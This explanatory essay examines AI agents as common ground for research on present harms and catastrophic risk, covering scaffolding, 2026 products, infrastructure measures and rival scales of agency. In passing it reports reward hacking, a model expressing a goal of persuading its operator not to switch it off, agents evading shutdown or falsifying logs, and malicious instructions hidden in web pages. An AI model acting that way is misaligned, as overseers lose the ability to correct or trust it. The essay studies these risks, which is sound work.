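# AI agents as a meeting point for research on present harms and catastrophic risk

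## What is an AI agent, and which two lines of research study its risks?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts directly in the world towards a goal, over many steps, with little human supervision. For example, an agent can buy a flight that a chatbot could only recommend. Two research communities, which have mostly worked separately, study the risks of agents. One studies the harm that AI systems cause now, and the other studies the possibility that more capable systems will cause harm on a very large scale.

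Suppose a person tells an agent to buy a flight to Chicago on Friday for under $400. The agent searches a booking site, compares fares, logs in to the person's account, pays and emails the ticket. Without instructions on these points, the agent also chooses the airline, the length of the layover and whether the fare is refundable, and decides to buy immediately rather than wait for a better price.

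### The parts of an agent and the people behind it

An agent is built around a model. In most current products this is a large language model, a program that has been trained on vast amounts of text and produces new text in response to its input. The model can write "search for Friday flights", but nothing happens until other software acts on those words. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call this software scaffolding, which they define as any way of structuring the calls to an AI system that helps it pursue a goal. Scaffolding can supply extra prompts, a memory, a planning routine and access to outside tools. Their example is AutoGPT, a framework that takes a high-level goal and repeatedly has a language model write out some reasoning, a plan, a criticism of the plan and an action.

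In the flight purchase, the scaffolding might first send the model the person's request and a list of available tools. The model's output names one of them, say a web browser, and gives the search to run. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the results to the model as new input. The next output opens the cheapest fare, a later one fills in the login form, and the cycle continues until the payment has gone through and the email has been sent. A tool here is any external system that the agent uses. Chan and colleagues use "tool" and "service" interchangeably and give a flight-booking website as an example. Some services offer agents an API, which is an interface for software; with others, the agent has to use the ordinary web page.

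Several parties stand behind the purchase:

- The **developer** builds the model or another part of the agent. There may be more than one, since one firm can train the model and another can write the scaffolding.
- The **deployer** runs the agent and offers it to users or customers.
- The **user** gives the agent its instructions. Here that is the traveller.
- The **service provider** maintains a system that the agent uses, such as the booking site, the payment system or the email service.
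- The **compute provider** supplies the hardware on which the agent runs.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both develops and deploys its own agents, but when Microsoft puts OpenAI's models into its products, Microsoft is the deployer. The roles can also overlap for users. A person who downloads scaffolding and connects it to a model over the internet has assembled an agent from parts that no company sold as an agent.

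These parties also see different parts of what the agent does. The deployer can in principle see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, although it may choose not to keep them, to protect the user's privacy. The booking site sees only the requests that reach it, and the traveller may see only the ticket. Agents also differ between customers of the same product. Each customer has an agent instance, which is one running copy with its own user, history, memory and tools, and the tools and prompts can change how that copy behaves. Chan and colleagues see this as a reason to monitor agents in use, because tests before release cannot cover whatever users and deployers later connect.

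Agency is a matter of degree. A page that lists fares has very little, and the flight-buying agent has a good deal more. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) divides agency into four characteristics: how loosely people specify the task, how directly the system affects the world, how strongly it pursues an objective and how far ahead it plans.

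### Agents in late 2026

Ordinary customers have only recently been able to have an AI agent buy them a flight. In February 2026 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report*, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, that agents could not yet plan and book travel, based on evidence from 2025. In September OpenAI introduced personal agents called "dots", which the company says can make travel arrangements, schedule meetings and debug computer systems (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*). Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user has closed the chat, though it asks for approval before sensitive actions (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). OpenAI added payments on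 November 13. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system in which the agent pays without access to the user's card details and every purchase requires a security check. It was at first available only to US subscribers to the company's Pro plan. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within a spending limit, a category or a time period (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*). The $400 instruction is an example. On December 2 the company opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*).

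Far more people ask AI about purchases than let it make them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, yet AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) describes a Bank of America survey in which 72% of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping. Large firms have adopted agents faster. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of survey respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

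Agents' reliability varies between models and between attempts at the same task. In November the payment network Visa (2026) published a test in which 22 models from 12 laboratories each attempted 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a television, three times. The customer left some requirements unsaid, and a model passed only if it drew out all of them in conversation and then correctly decided whether to buy. The models passed 57.2% of runs, with the best passing 82.2% and the worst 28.9%, and they got all three attempts at a task right only 34.2% of the time. The standard was demanding, since a model that bought a suitable television by luck still failed, but the test left out checkout and payment, so it did not measure the riskiest steps of the flight purchase. Visa also found that 23% of US consumers trusted AI to handle payments for them.

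### Two research communities

Researchers often call the first line of work fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics (FATE). "AI ethics" is a looser name for much the same field. FATE studies **present harms**, the harms that AI systems cause now, such as fraud, privacy leaks, discrimination and costly errors. In their 2023 paper on harms, Chan and colleagues write that FATE researchers have established such harms in areas such as health care, finance, policing and online recommendations, and that these harms often fall disproportionately on marginalised communities.

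FATE researchers tend to study the institutions that use a model as well as the model itself. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. They write that when a system fails, safety researchers often diagnose a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers see a social and technical arrangement that repeats old inequities at scale. FATE researchers therefore treat responsibility for the harm as a central question. If the agent bought a non-refundable ticket for the wrong Friday, they would ask who bears the loss, whether the traveller can contest it, and whether some groups of travellers suffer such errors more than others.

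The other line of research, commonly called AI safety, is mainly concerned with **catastrophic risk**, the possibility of very large and perhaps irreversible harm from AI. The worry is as old as computing, and Bengio and colleagues find it in the work of Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. Roytburg and Miller trace the modern field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines that would surpass human intelligence and might escape human control. A later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into a technical programme. The problems it described included unintended side effects, reward hacking (a system scores well on its objective without doing what its designers wanted) and supervising work that people cannot fully check.

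One route to catastrophe is **loss of oversight**, in which the people responsible for an agent cannot see, correct or stop what it does. The term also covers minor failures, such as an agent that runs up a card bill by buying tickets after the traveller has cancelled the order. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower term, "loss of control", for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. This would require systems that can undermine control, tend to use that ability, and are used in a setting that lets them. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

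Researchers disagree about what the term "AI safety" should cover. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against limiting it to catastrophic harm from future systems, because work on present systems would then count as safety research only if someone could show that it also reduced the future danger.

The two communities disagree partly because they accept different kinds of evidence. FATE researchers can usually point to a deployed system and the people it hurt, while safety researchers often use experiments on models to infer what stronger ones might do in use. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma," because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed. But the two approaches overlap, since FATE researchers have also called for anticipating harms.

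According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), the two lines of research also compete over attention, public awareness, preparedness and funding. Critics of safety research say that speculation about extinction draws talent and money away from people whom AI is already harming, which Roytburg and Miller call the "distraction argument". Critics of research on present harms complain that calls for justice or inclusivity are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

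Both pairs of researchers have tried to measure how separate the two fields are. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. But they also classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as "mixed", based on keywords from both fields, so the boundary is less clear than the first figure alone would imply. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model read 3,555 papers and grade how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two sets of concerns. It placed 95.4% in a category they call disengagement. Only 32 papers attacked the other field outright, and 59 tried to connect the two.

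Those grades are rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model and the human checkers was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 only after the humans read the model's reasons and revised some of their own scores. A technical paper on noisy data also has little reason to discuss the other field. Still, indifference looks much more common in the literature than hostility.

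Both communities study agents, but they came to the subject differently. FATE researchers already had a large body of work on automated decision-making in courts, hospitals and public services, where software reaches decisions without a person in between. An agent also carries those decisions out. Safety researchers considered agents from the start, because a system that could escape control would have to make long plans and execute them alone. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find that the emphasis still differs, with ethics papers focusing on harm to people who interact with agents and safety papers on agents that act by themselves or with other agents.

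In their 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues give examples of risks that would concern each line of research. A company might ask an agent to find and hire the people who will contribute most over the long term, and let it screen résumés, hold interviews, make the final choice and assess the results. Bias in such an agent could go unnoticed for years and become entrenched in the company. In another example, an agent as skilled as a working scientist might help a group without expertise design a biological or chemical weapon.

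Several writers on AI ethics object that the word "agent" hides the people who build and run the software, and their responsibility for it. Chan and colleagues share this concern but keep the word. They separate agency from responsibility, arguing that people can be responsible for what their agents do, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm.

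## Why do some researchers want one agenda for present and catastrophic harm?

An agent that buys the wrong ticket and an agent that evades attempts to shut it down look like problems for different specialists. Several researchers think the two problems overlap enough for one set of measures to help with both. None of them sets out the whole argument in one place. The five premises below are a reconstruction from their separate papers:

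1. The more agency an AI system has, the greater the risk of both present and catastrophic harm.
2. Everyday failures of agents and losses of oversight have causes in common.
3. Dealing with either requires the same information about agents and the same points at which someone can step in.
4. Present harms give firms and regulators a reason to pay for these measures now.
5. What they build now will still work on more capable agents.

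If all five premises hold, a bank that logs its agents' payments to settle disputes with customers is also building some protection against a catastrophe. If only the last premise fails, the logs still help settle disputes, but they may be useless against a system that can falsify them. The researchers state some premises much more firmly than others, and they are firmest on the first and third.

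### Delegating to a system that acts

Chan and colleagues make the most direct case for the first premise in a 2023 paper, where they trace two sets of harms to the same four characteristics of agency. The first set consists of slow, widespread harms of the kind that FATE researchers already study. The paper's example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The second set is closer to safety researchers' concerns. Institutions might hand one function after another to AI systems, each judging its own share of the risk too small to worry about, until people could no longer understand or control the decisions that governed them.

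The paper also covers reward hacking. In one boat-racing game, a system trained to maximise its score left the track and kept circling, scoring well without finishing the race. The same fault could do serious harm in finance or health care. Chan and colleagues then consider goals useful for almost any purpose, such as acquiring money or power. They cite a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues, in which more reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express such goals, including the goal of persuading its operator not to switch it off. Chan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this result, because expressing a goal in text is different from pursuing it in the world.

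Few writers on agents dispute the general form of the first premise. Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report* that agents' failures can do more harm than those of other AI systems because people may have no chance to intervene.

The most developed support for the second premise comes from legal scholarship. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) treats the control of AI agents as a case of what economists call the principal-agent problem. A principal delegates a task, and an agent, in this older sense, carries it out. Shareholders delegate to managers, for example, and clients to lawyers. The agent usually knows more about the work than the principal does and may have different aims. Supervising every step would leave the principal little reason to delegate.

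Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This creates a problem of unequal information, because the user has limited information beforehand about what the agent can do and may struggle to find out afterwards how it made the money. The agent's authority is also unclear, since the instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable. Kolt adds a problem of loyalty, which is whether the agent acts in the user's best interests and asks for consent where appropriate, and a problem of further delegation, because the agent may pass work to other agents.

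Both everyday and catastrophic failures fit this description. An agent with an incomplete goal may achieve the part that is easy to measure at the expense of the rest, as when it makes a profit for an online shop through unethical practices. In 1960, Norbert Wiener warned of a more alarming case, in which people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it. He wrote that they had better be sure the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. According to Kolt, the questions that the $1 million example raises are central to both AI safety and AI ethics.

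However, present and catastrophic harms may have different causes even if the same description fits both. Bengio and colleagues distinguish today's unintended behaviour from loss of control. An agent can make a careless purchase without being able to undermine oversight. Kolt's analogy gives researchers a reason to look for shared causes, but they would need evidence from actual failures to show that those causes exist.

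The analogy is also imperfect because the usual remedies were designed for people. An employer can offer an employee a bonus, monitor their work or dismiss them. Kolt doubts that financial rewards would change how an AI agent pursues its goal, or that ordinary monitoring could keep up with its speed and scale, and finds it unclear how anyone could fine it. The comparison does not settle the law either, since the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American statement of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it.

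Kolt therefore turns to the people and systems around the agent and proposes three principles: inclusivity, visibility and liability. Inclusivity means that an agent should serve wider social interests as well as its user's. The classic principal-agent problem is about protecting the principal, so an agent that deceived an airline to get its user a cheap flight could still count as loyal. Inclusivity matters for a joint agenda because FATE researchers are often concerned with people who never gave the agent an instruction.

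### What someone would need to know

In their 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues assert the third premise with little hedging, writing that addressing the risks of agents "requires visibility". They reach this conclusion by examining several kinds of risk and the information needed to address each.

To deal with malicious use, authorities need to know how people use agents and who is responsible when an agent causes harm. To judge whether a society relies too heavily on agents, they need to know how much it relies on them and whether the agents perform well enough to justify it. The worst effects of biased hiring may be visible only across many companies. A group of agents can do damage even when each one behaves acceptably. The paper compares this to the 2010 "flash crash", in which automated trading programs entered a destabilising feedback loop. An agent may also create other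 agents to do parts of its task, and anyone trying to stop it would then have to find those too.

The paper compares visibility into agents with how people already oversee those who act for them. Employers hold performance reviews, shareholders receive audited accounts, and citizens can request government records. These arrangements serve several purposes, so information about agents plausibly could too.

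Chan and colleagues present identifiers, monitoring and logs as options that need more research rather than calling for their immediate implementation, partly because of the harm to privacy and the power that such measures could give to governments and large companies. They also accept that information is not enough, since the people an agent harms may have no power to act on it.

In December 2023 OpenAI, a leading developer, published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit and colleagues. Some of its practices are related to measures that Chan and colleagues later catalogued, and Kolt cites it on the danger that a failure in one agent could spread to others. The paper is weaker support for the third premise, because a company can recommend good practices without believing that the same ones would prevent both fraud and catastrophe.

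### Driver training and traffic lights

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed plan for shared measures. It defines agent infrastructure as technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with and affect their surroundings. The definition excludes the memory and computing power an agent needs to run.

They contrast this with changing the agent itself, for example by training it to follow instructions or filtering its model's training data. In their analogy to road safety, a city needs driver training, which changes the driver, as well as traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which change what happens when drivers of varying ability meet on the road. Similarly, training can make an agent less likely to obey malicious instructions hidden in a web page, but it is hard to make any agent fully resistant.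 A booking site also cannot control how other companies train the agents that visit it.

Infrastructure can reinforce training by restricting whom an agent can deal with. Web browsers warn users about sites that lack HTTPS, the protocol for secure connections, which pressures the sites' owners to adopt it. A certification system could likewise warn a shop or another agent against dealing with agents that lack certain safeguards.

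Agent infrastructure has three functions in this scheme. **Attribution** connects actions and other information to particular agents, users or other parties. **Interaction** covers ways to shape how agents deal with others. **Response** means detecting and remedying harmful actions. The paper lists nine measures under these headings, and the table applies them to the flight purchase.

| Function | Measure | Possible use in the flight purchase |
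|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links the purchase to the traveller or a company, without necessarily making the name public |
| Attribution | Certification | Assures the booking site that the agent has some property, such as deleting card details after use |
| Attribution | Agent identifier | Labels the traveller's own agent instance and can carry its certificates |
| Interaction | Agent channel | Gives agents a separate entrance to the site, which the site can close without shutting out human customers |
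| Interaction | Oversight layer | Flags an unusual payment and lets the traveller reject it |
| Interaction | Inter-agent communication | Lets the traveller's agent and an airline's agent exchange offers in a common format |
| Interaction | Commitment device | Holds the money in escrow until the airline issues the ticket |
| Response | Incident reporting | Lets the airline, or its agent, report that the traveller's agent sent it malicious code |
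| Response | Rollback | Cancels a ticket that the agent bought by mistake |

These measures do not all address the same dangers. Chan and colleagues consider communication protocols and commitment devices most important for preventing failures of cooperation between agents. Oversight layers and rollbacks are most useful against misuse and against agents that depart from their users' intentions. Identity binding and identifiers can help with both cooperation and harm, so they fit the idea of a joint agenda best. But an identifier has little use until other parties recognise it, whereas a firm can benefit from an oversight layer even if no other firm has one. Chan and colleagues do not say which measures should come first.

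It also leaves out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment, which it says would need broader economic and political responses. It describes infrastructure as a platform for policies and norms. A system that traces a purchase to a particular person, for example, does not settle whether that person, the deployer or the developer should pay for a mistake.

The agenda has since gained wider backing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) included it in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a July report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They found the most agreement on attribution, which developers increasingly handle through identity credentials made for agents. Tools for detecting and remedying harm were less mature, and most monitoring still took place inside individual systems. Some popular agents ignored even "robots.txt" files,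 a simple, long-standing convention that website owners use to state which pages automated visitors should avoid.

### Who would pay, and how long the measures would last

The Singapore Consensus offers the clearest support for the fourth premise. Bengio and colleagues call concerns about reliability and security leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents, so a firm that wants to sell agents has a commercial reason to address them. The infrastructure paper makes a similar point about online shopping, which secure payments over HTTPS helped turn into a market worth trillions of dollars. Platforms also have a reason to link accounts to real people, since this would make some kinds of fraud harder. One person took millions of dollars from Spotify by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it.

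But Chan and colleagues doubt that the market will supply enough of these measures. An AI company that earned money from its agents' purchases might be reluctant to give customers detailed control over spending. Companies might avoid reporting incidents to protect their reputations, and merchants might resist rollbacks because reversible orders make demand harder to predict. Markets can also reward the appearance of safety. TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and Benjamin Edelman presented evidence in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

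The Singapore Consensus similarly warns that market incentives alone had not been enough to prevent some prominent recent AI incidents, even though researchers had known for years how to mitigate their causes. So present harms do give companies a motive to pay for mitigation, but that motive is probably too weak without regulation or liability.

The fifth premise has a strong and a weak form. Chan and colleagues come close to the strong one in their infrastructure paper. They expect progress on infrastructure to prepare society for more advanced agents, and consider its core ideas largely independent of how an agent is built. The Singapore Consensus supports the weaker claim that managing AI harms now will build knowledge of how to do so before greater risks arrive. That could be true even if every present tool needed replacing. Kolt's doubts about monitoring very fast agents that take surprising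 actions count mainly against the strong form, which nobody can fully test until such agents exist.

Setting standards early is also risky, because a flawed standard can be hard to replace. The Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that make up the internet, lets any network claim to have a route to any other. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally brought it down worldwide. Networks have still been slow to adopt a version that verifies such claims. Agent protocols could also be hard to replace, because a firm that left a common protocol before others did would lose business with those still using it.

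### Could one concern crowd out the other?

A joint agenda may serve one concern at the other's expense. FATE researchers worry that catastrophic risk will gradually take over the agenda. The *International AI Safety Report* shows how the scope of a shared project can change. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, environmental effects and copyright, but the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues reasonably explain that other bodies, including a United Nations panel, assess the wider effects. Still, anyone who relied on the report for evidence about bias would now have to look elsewhere.

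Safety researchers, by contrast, have reason to worry about relying on payment firms and shops for funding, because these companies would presumably fund whatever reduces fraud and refunds. An agent that a company uses only internally may never buy anything, so these funders could overlook it, even though Chan and colleagues think visibility into internal use may be particularly important at banks and cloud providers.

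Some critics would object to the agenda even if it divided its attention fairly, because preparing for more capable agents can make their arrival seem inevitable. Chan and colleagues answer a similar charge in the 2023 paper, writing that people can campaign to ban some uses of agents while also working to reduce the harm in case the campaign fails. They concede that such work can add to a sense of inevitability, and suggest careful framing. Such framing seems a weak safeguard once companies have built products around the new protocols.

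The best reply to the general objection is that the two communities can share particular measures without merging their priorities. An identifier that helps a cheated traveller find the deployer could also help an investigator find whoever runs a dangerous agent, and neither use interferes with the other. Where a measure helps with only one concern, its supporters can argue for it separately, as they would have to for unemployment policy or for tests that detect whether a model is hiding its abilities. The visibility paper proposes a useful limit on collecting information, with more collected only where an agent's activity carries more risk. The reply is convincing for measures that serve both concerns. It is less convincing for money and attention, which remain limited, and none of these papers proposes a way to divide them.

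## Can the degree of agency measure both kinds of risk?

The case for a joint agenda depends on the assumption that an AI system's risks grow with its agency. To test this, researchers need to measure a system's agency. They have proposed several scales, but these measure different things, so the same product can score near the top of one scale and near the bottom of another.

### Four characteristics

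Chan and colleagues do not draw a line between agents and other software. Their 2023 paper lists four characteristics and treats a system as more agentic the more of them it has, particularly in combination:

- **Underspecification** is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal set by its operators or designers without concrete instructions on how to do it.
- **Directness of impact** is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening.
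- **Goal-directedness** is the degree to which it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- **Long-term planning** is the degree to which its design or training leads it to make decisions that depend on one another over time in pursuit of a goal, or to make predictions over a long period.

The words "as if" in the third definition matter, because they let the paper avoid the question of whether software has intentions or experiences.

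Their example is a literature review. A researcher using a search engine types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the researcher no longer has to choose the papers and may no longer be able to.

In their 2024 paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues condense the list into one definition. They define agency as the degree to which a system acts directly on the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human involvement and few instructions on how to achieve them. An image classifier therefore has little agency. A language model alone does not count as an agent either, though scaffolding can make it more agentic. The short definition is easier to use, but neither paper explains how to weigh the characteristics against each other. It is unclear, for example, whether a system that plans months ahead but only gives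 advice has more agency than one that acts instantly on a narrow task.

The 2023 paper also separates agency from autonomy, which it defines as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. Chan and colleagues call many factory robots autonomous but deny that they have agency, because the robots work within the factory and affect only the product they are making. By the paper's own scales, "very little agency" would be more accurate, since a welding robot does act on the world directly.

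Chan and colleagues say their work continues FATE research on automated decision-making, but they emphasise systems that receive a task without low-level instructions and systems that make decisions in open-ended environments over long periods. Few such systems were in public use in 2023.

### Rival scales

Scales of machine independence are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The best-known descendant is the set of driving-automation levels that carmakers and regulators use.

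Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, rate an agent by how much it leaves its user to do. At level 1 the user is an operator: the traveller runs the search and the agent helps on request. At level 2 the two collaborate and divide the work. At level 3 the agent leads and consults the traveller about preferences such as layovers. At level 4 the agent contacts the traveller only when it is stuck or needs approval, for instance to pay. At level 5 the traveller can watch and, in an emergency, switch the agent off.

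They treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, because a developer can build the same model and tools into a product at any of the five levels. They also define agency differently from Chan and colleagues, as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends heavily on tools. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs unsupervised all day has high autonomy and low agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has low autonomy and high agency.

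Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, rate systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Generality, the range of tasks a system can handle, has no counterpart in the 2023 list. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how consequential that environment is. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy but only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect only the game. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for both.

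Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call efficacy a loose proxy for an agent's causal power. They classify environments as simulated, mediated (the system affects the world only through people) or physical. Efficacy is awkward to apply to online agents. An agent that pays for a flight needs no human intermediary and touches no physical object, so it falls between mediated and physical.

Four researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, make the strongest claim about autonomy and risk in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). They use five levels based on how far the model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the program prints the model's output. At successive levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, selects tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes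 and runs its own code beyond predefined constraints. The researchers oppose building such agents because that freedom could let a system override human control. They see a better balance of risk and benefit in agents that leave people some control.

Other researchers see possible exceptions. Feng and colleagues think level 5 may be justified in a closed environment, or where someone can show that users' interventions make the results worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel would accept full autonomy only for a contained, reliably aligned system with limited capabilities. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of artificial general intelligence expect it to help with problems such as climate change and hunger, but argue that people should keep some control over it too.

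Their analysis is useful to the joint agenda because it considers fourteen values separately. Risks to privacy, safety and security rise with autonomy. Risks to equity come largely from the underlying model, so they are present at every level of autonomy, although more autonomous agents may displace more workers. If this is right, FATE researchers could learn little from a rating of autonomy about whether a system treats some groups worse than others, which is one of their main concerns. The paper bases its classification on a reading of product descriptions, surveys, news and earlier research, and does not measure harm at each level.

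The scales can also give the same system conflicting ratings. Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, ranks near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale because it writes and runs new code, but well below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale because by default its user must approve each action. The meaning of "agent" also varies. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes one scale that reserves the word for fully autonomous AI, and points out that most products sold as agents would not qualify.

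### Rating four systems

The table rates four imagined systems on the 2023 characteristics. The ratings are rough judgements, and another reader could place several of them one step higher or lower.

| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that scores CVs for a recruiter | Low | Low, if the recruiter reads every CV | Medium | Low |
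| Chatbot that explains a shop's refund policy | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Agent that buys a flight | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Team of agents told to make a company's AI models cheaper to train | High | High, within the company's computers | High | High |

The classifier and the chatbot have the least agency and the research team has the most. Expected harm also depends on how often people use a system, how often it fails and how much harm each failure does. If the classifier scores a million suitable applicants and wrongly screens out 2% of them, 20,000 people, perhaps disproportionately from one group, lose the chance of an interview. If the flight agent makes 10,000 purchases of up to $400 and gets 1% wrong, the tickets cost at most $40,000 in total. These figures are invented, but they show how a widely used system with little agency can do more damage than an agent with few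 customers.

The classifier's rating can also change without any change to the software. If the employer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score, the classifier's directness of impact becomes high. The same would happen in practice if the recruiter stopped reading the low-scoring CVs.

The research team is harder to assess. On most days its failures might only waste computing time, but its worst possible failure could be very serious, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely that is. The ratings don't provide that estimate, but they help explain why someone might worry, since the agents could make many connected decisions before a person noticed a problem.

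The ratings do help to compare two versions of the same system. If the shop lets its chatbot issue refunds without approval, a misunderstanding that once produced a wrong answer can now cost the shop money. Everything else is the same, so the extra risk comes from the increase in agency.

A single rating for the research team would also hide large differences between its tasks. Nine contributors to *ZGCM-1* (2026), a project to build an open AI model, rated AI's autonomy in eleven kinds of work on a five-level scale. They rated running experiments and deploying models at level 4, but designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms at level 2. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) quotes Anthropic's published overall figures for its own research, in which its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the work and is not fully autonomous in any measured part. *Handoff* warns that such totals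 can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, and recommends reporting those lines separately.

### Measuring agents in use

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required a minimum degree of agency for inclusion. A product had to reach at least level 2 on the scale based on the user's role, make at least three tool calls by itself, have permission to change things on a computer, and handle incomplete instructions. Thirty products met these and other criteria, such as public availability and the developer's size or prominence. Chat assistants mostly operated at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents were often at level 1 or 2 while a customer was designing them and at levels 3 to 5 once they were running.

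The researchers based these levels on public documents and did not test the agents' behaviour. Many products also spanned several levels. ChatGPT Agent ranged from levels 2 to 4, so its user might not know beforehand whether it would answer a request or act on a website.

Feng and colleagues propose going further with an experiment in which an evaluator first runs an agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the evaluator repeats the tasks with a user who gives approvals, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent reaches that rate. The least user involvement it needs to do so determines its level. However, this seems to measure how much help an agent needs, which is close to measuring capability. A very capable agent could succeed without help even if the product it runs in asks the user's permission for every payment.

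Anthropic has measured what happens in actual use. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude scored 998,481 tool calls from the company's business customers and other developers for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores. Some of the groups at the extremes were:

| Activity | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
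| Checking that a computer system is running | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Planting hidden code that steals access keys | 8.0 | 6.0 |

High autonomy and high risk clearly do not always occur together. But Anthropic chose these examples because they were extreme, so they do not show how closely the two scores are related overall. The company also could not tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes that many of the apparent thefts were security tests. The risk score of 2.2 for cryptocurrency trading looks low for something that can lose money within seconds. Only 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic regards the 73% as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw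 human involvement where there was none.

In Claude Code, Anthropic could also measure how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Turn duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work sooner.

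The autonomy users give an agent also varies with their experience. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some of them had apparently switched from checking every step to watching the agent and stepping in, so fewer approvals did not necessarily mean less oversight.

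Researchers can also measure what agents could do by looking at their tools. Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools for agents in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute. Some tools only read or analyse information, while action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending money. Action tools grew from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from downloads, which do not show whether an agent ever called the tool.

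Other attempts are much weaker. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) gives its highest score by a wide margin to a system called Airi, but Airi's own developer assessed it. The scores for the other five systems are provisional and based on documentation.

None of these studies compares agency ratings with a record of harm across many systems. They show that parts of agency can be measured, but not that the measurements predict either kind of risk.

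### Necessary, sufficient or a multiplier?

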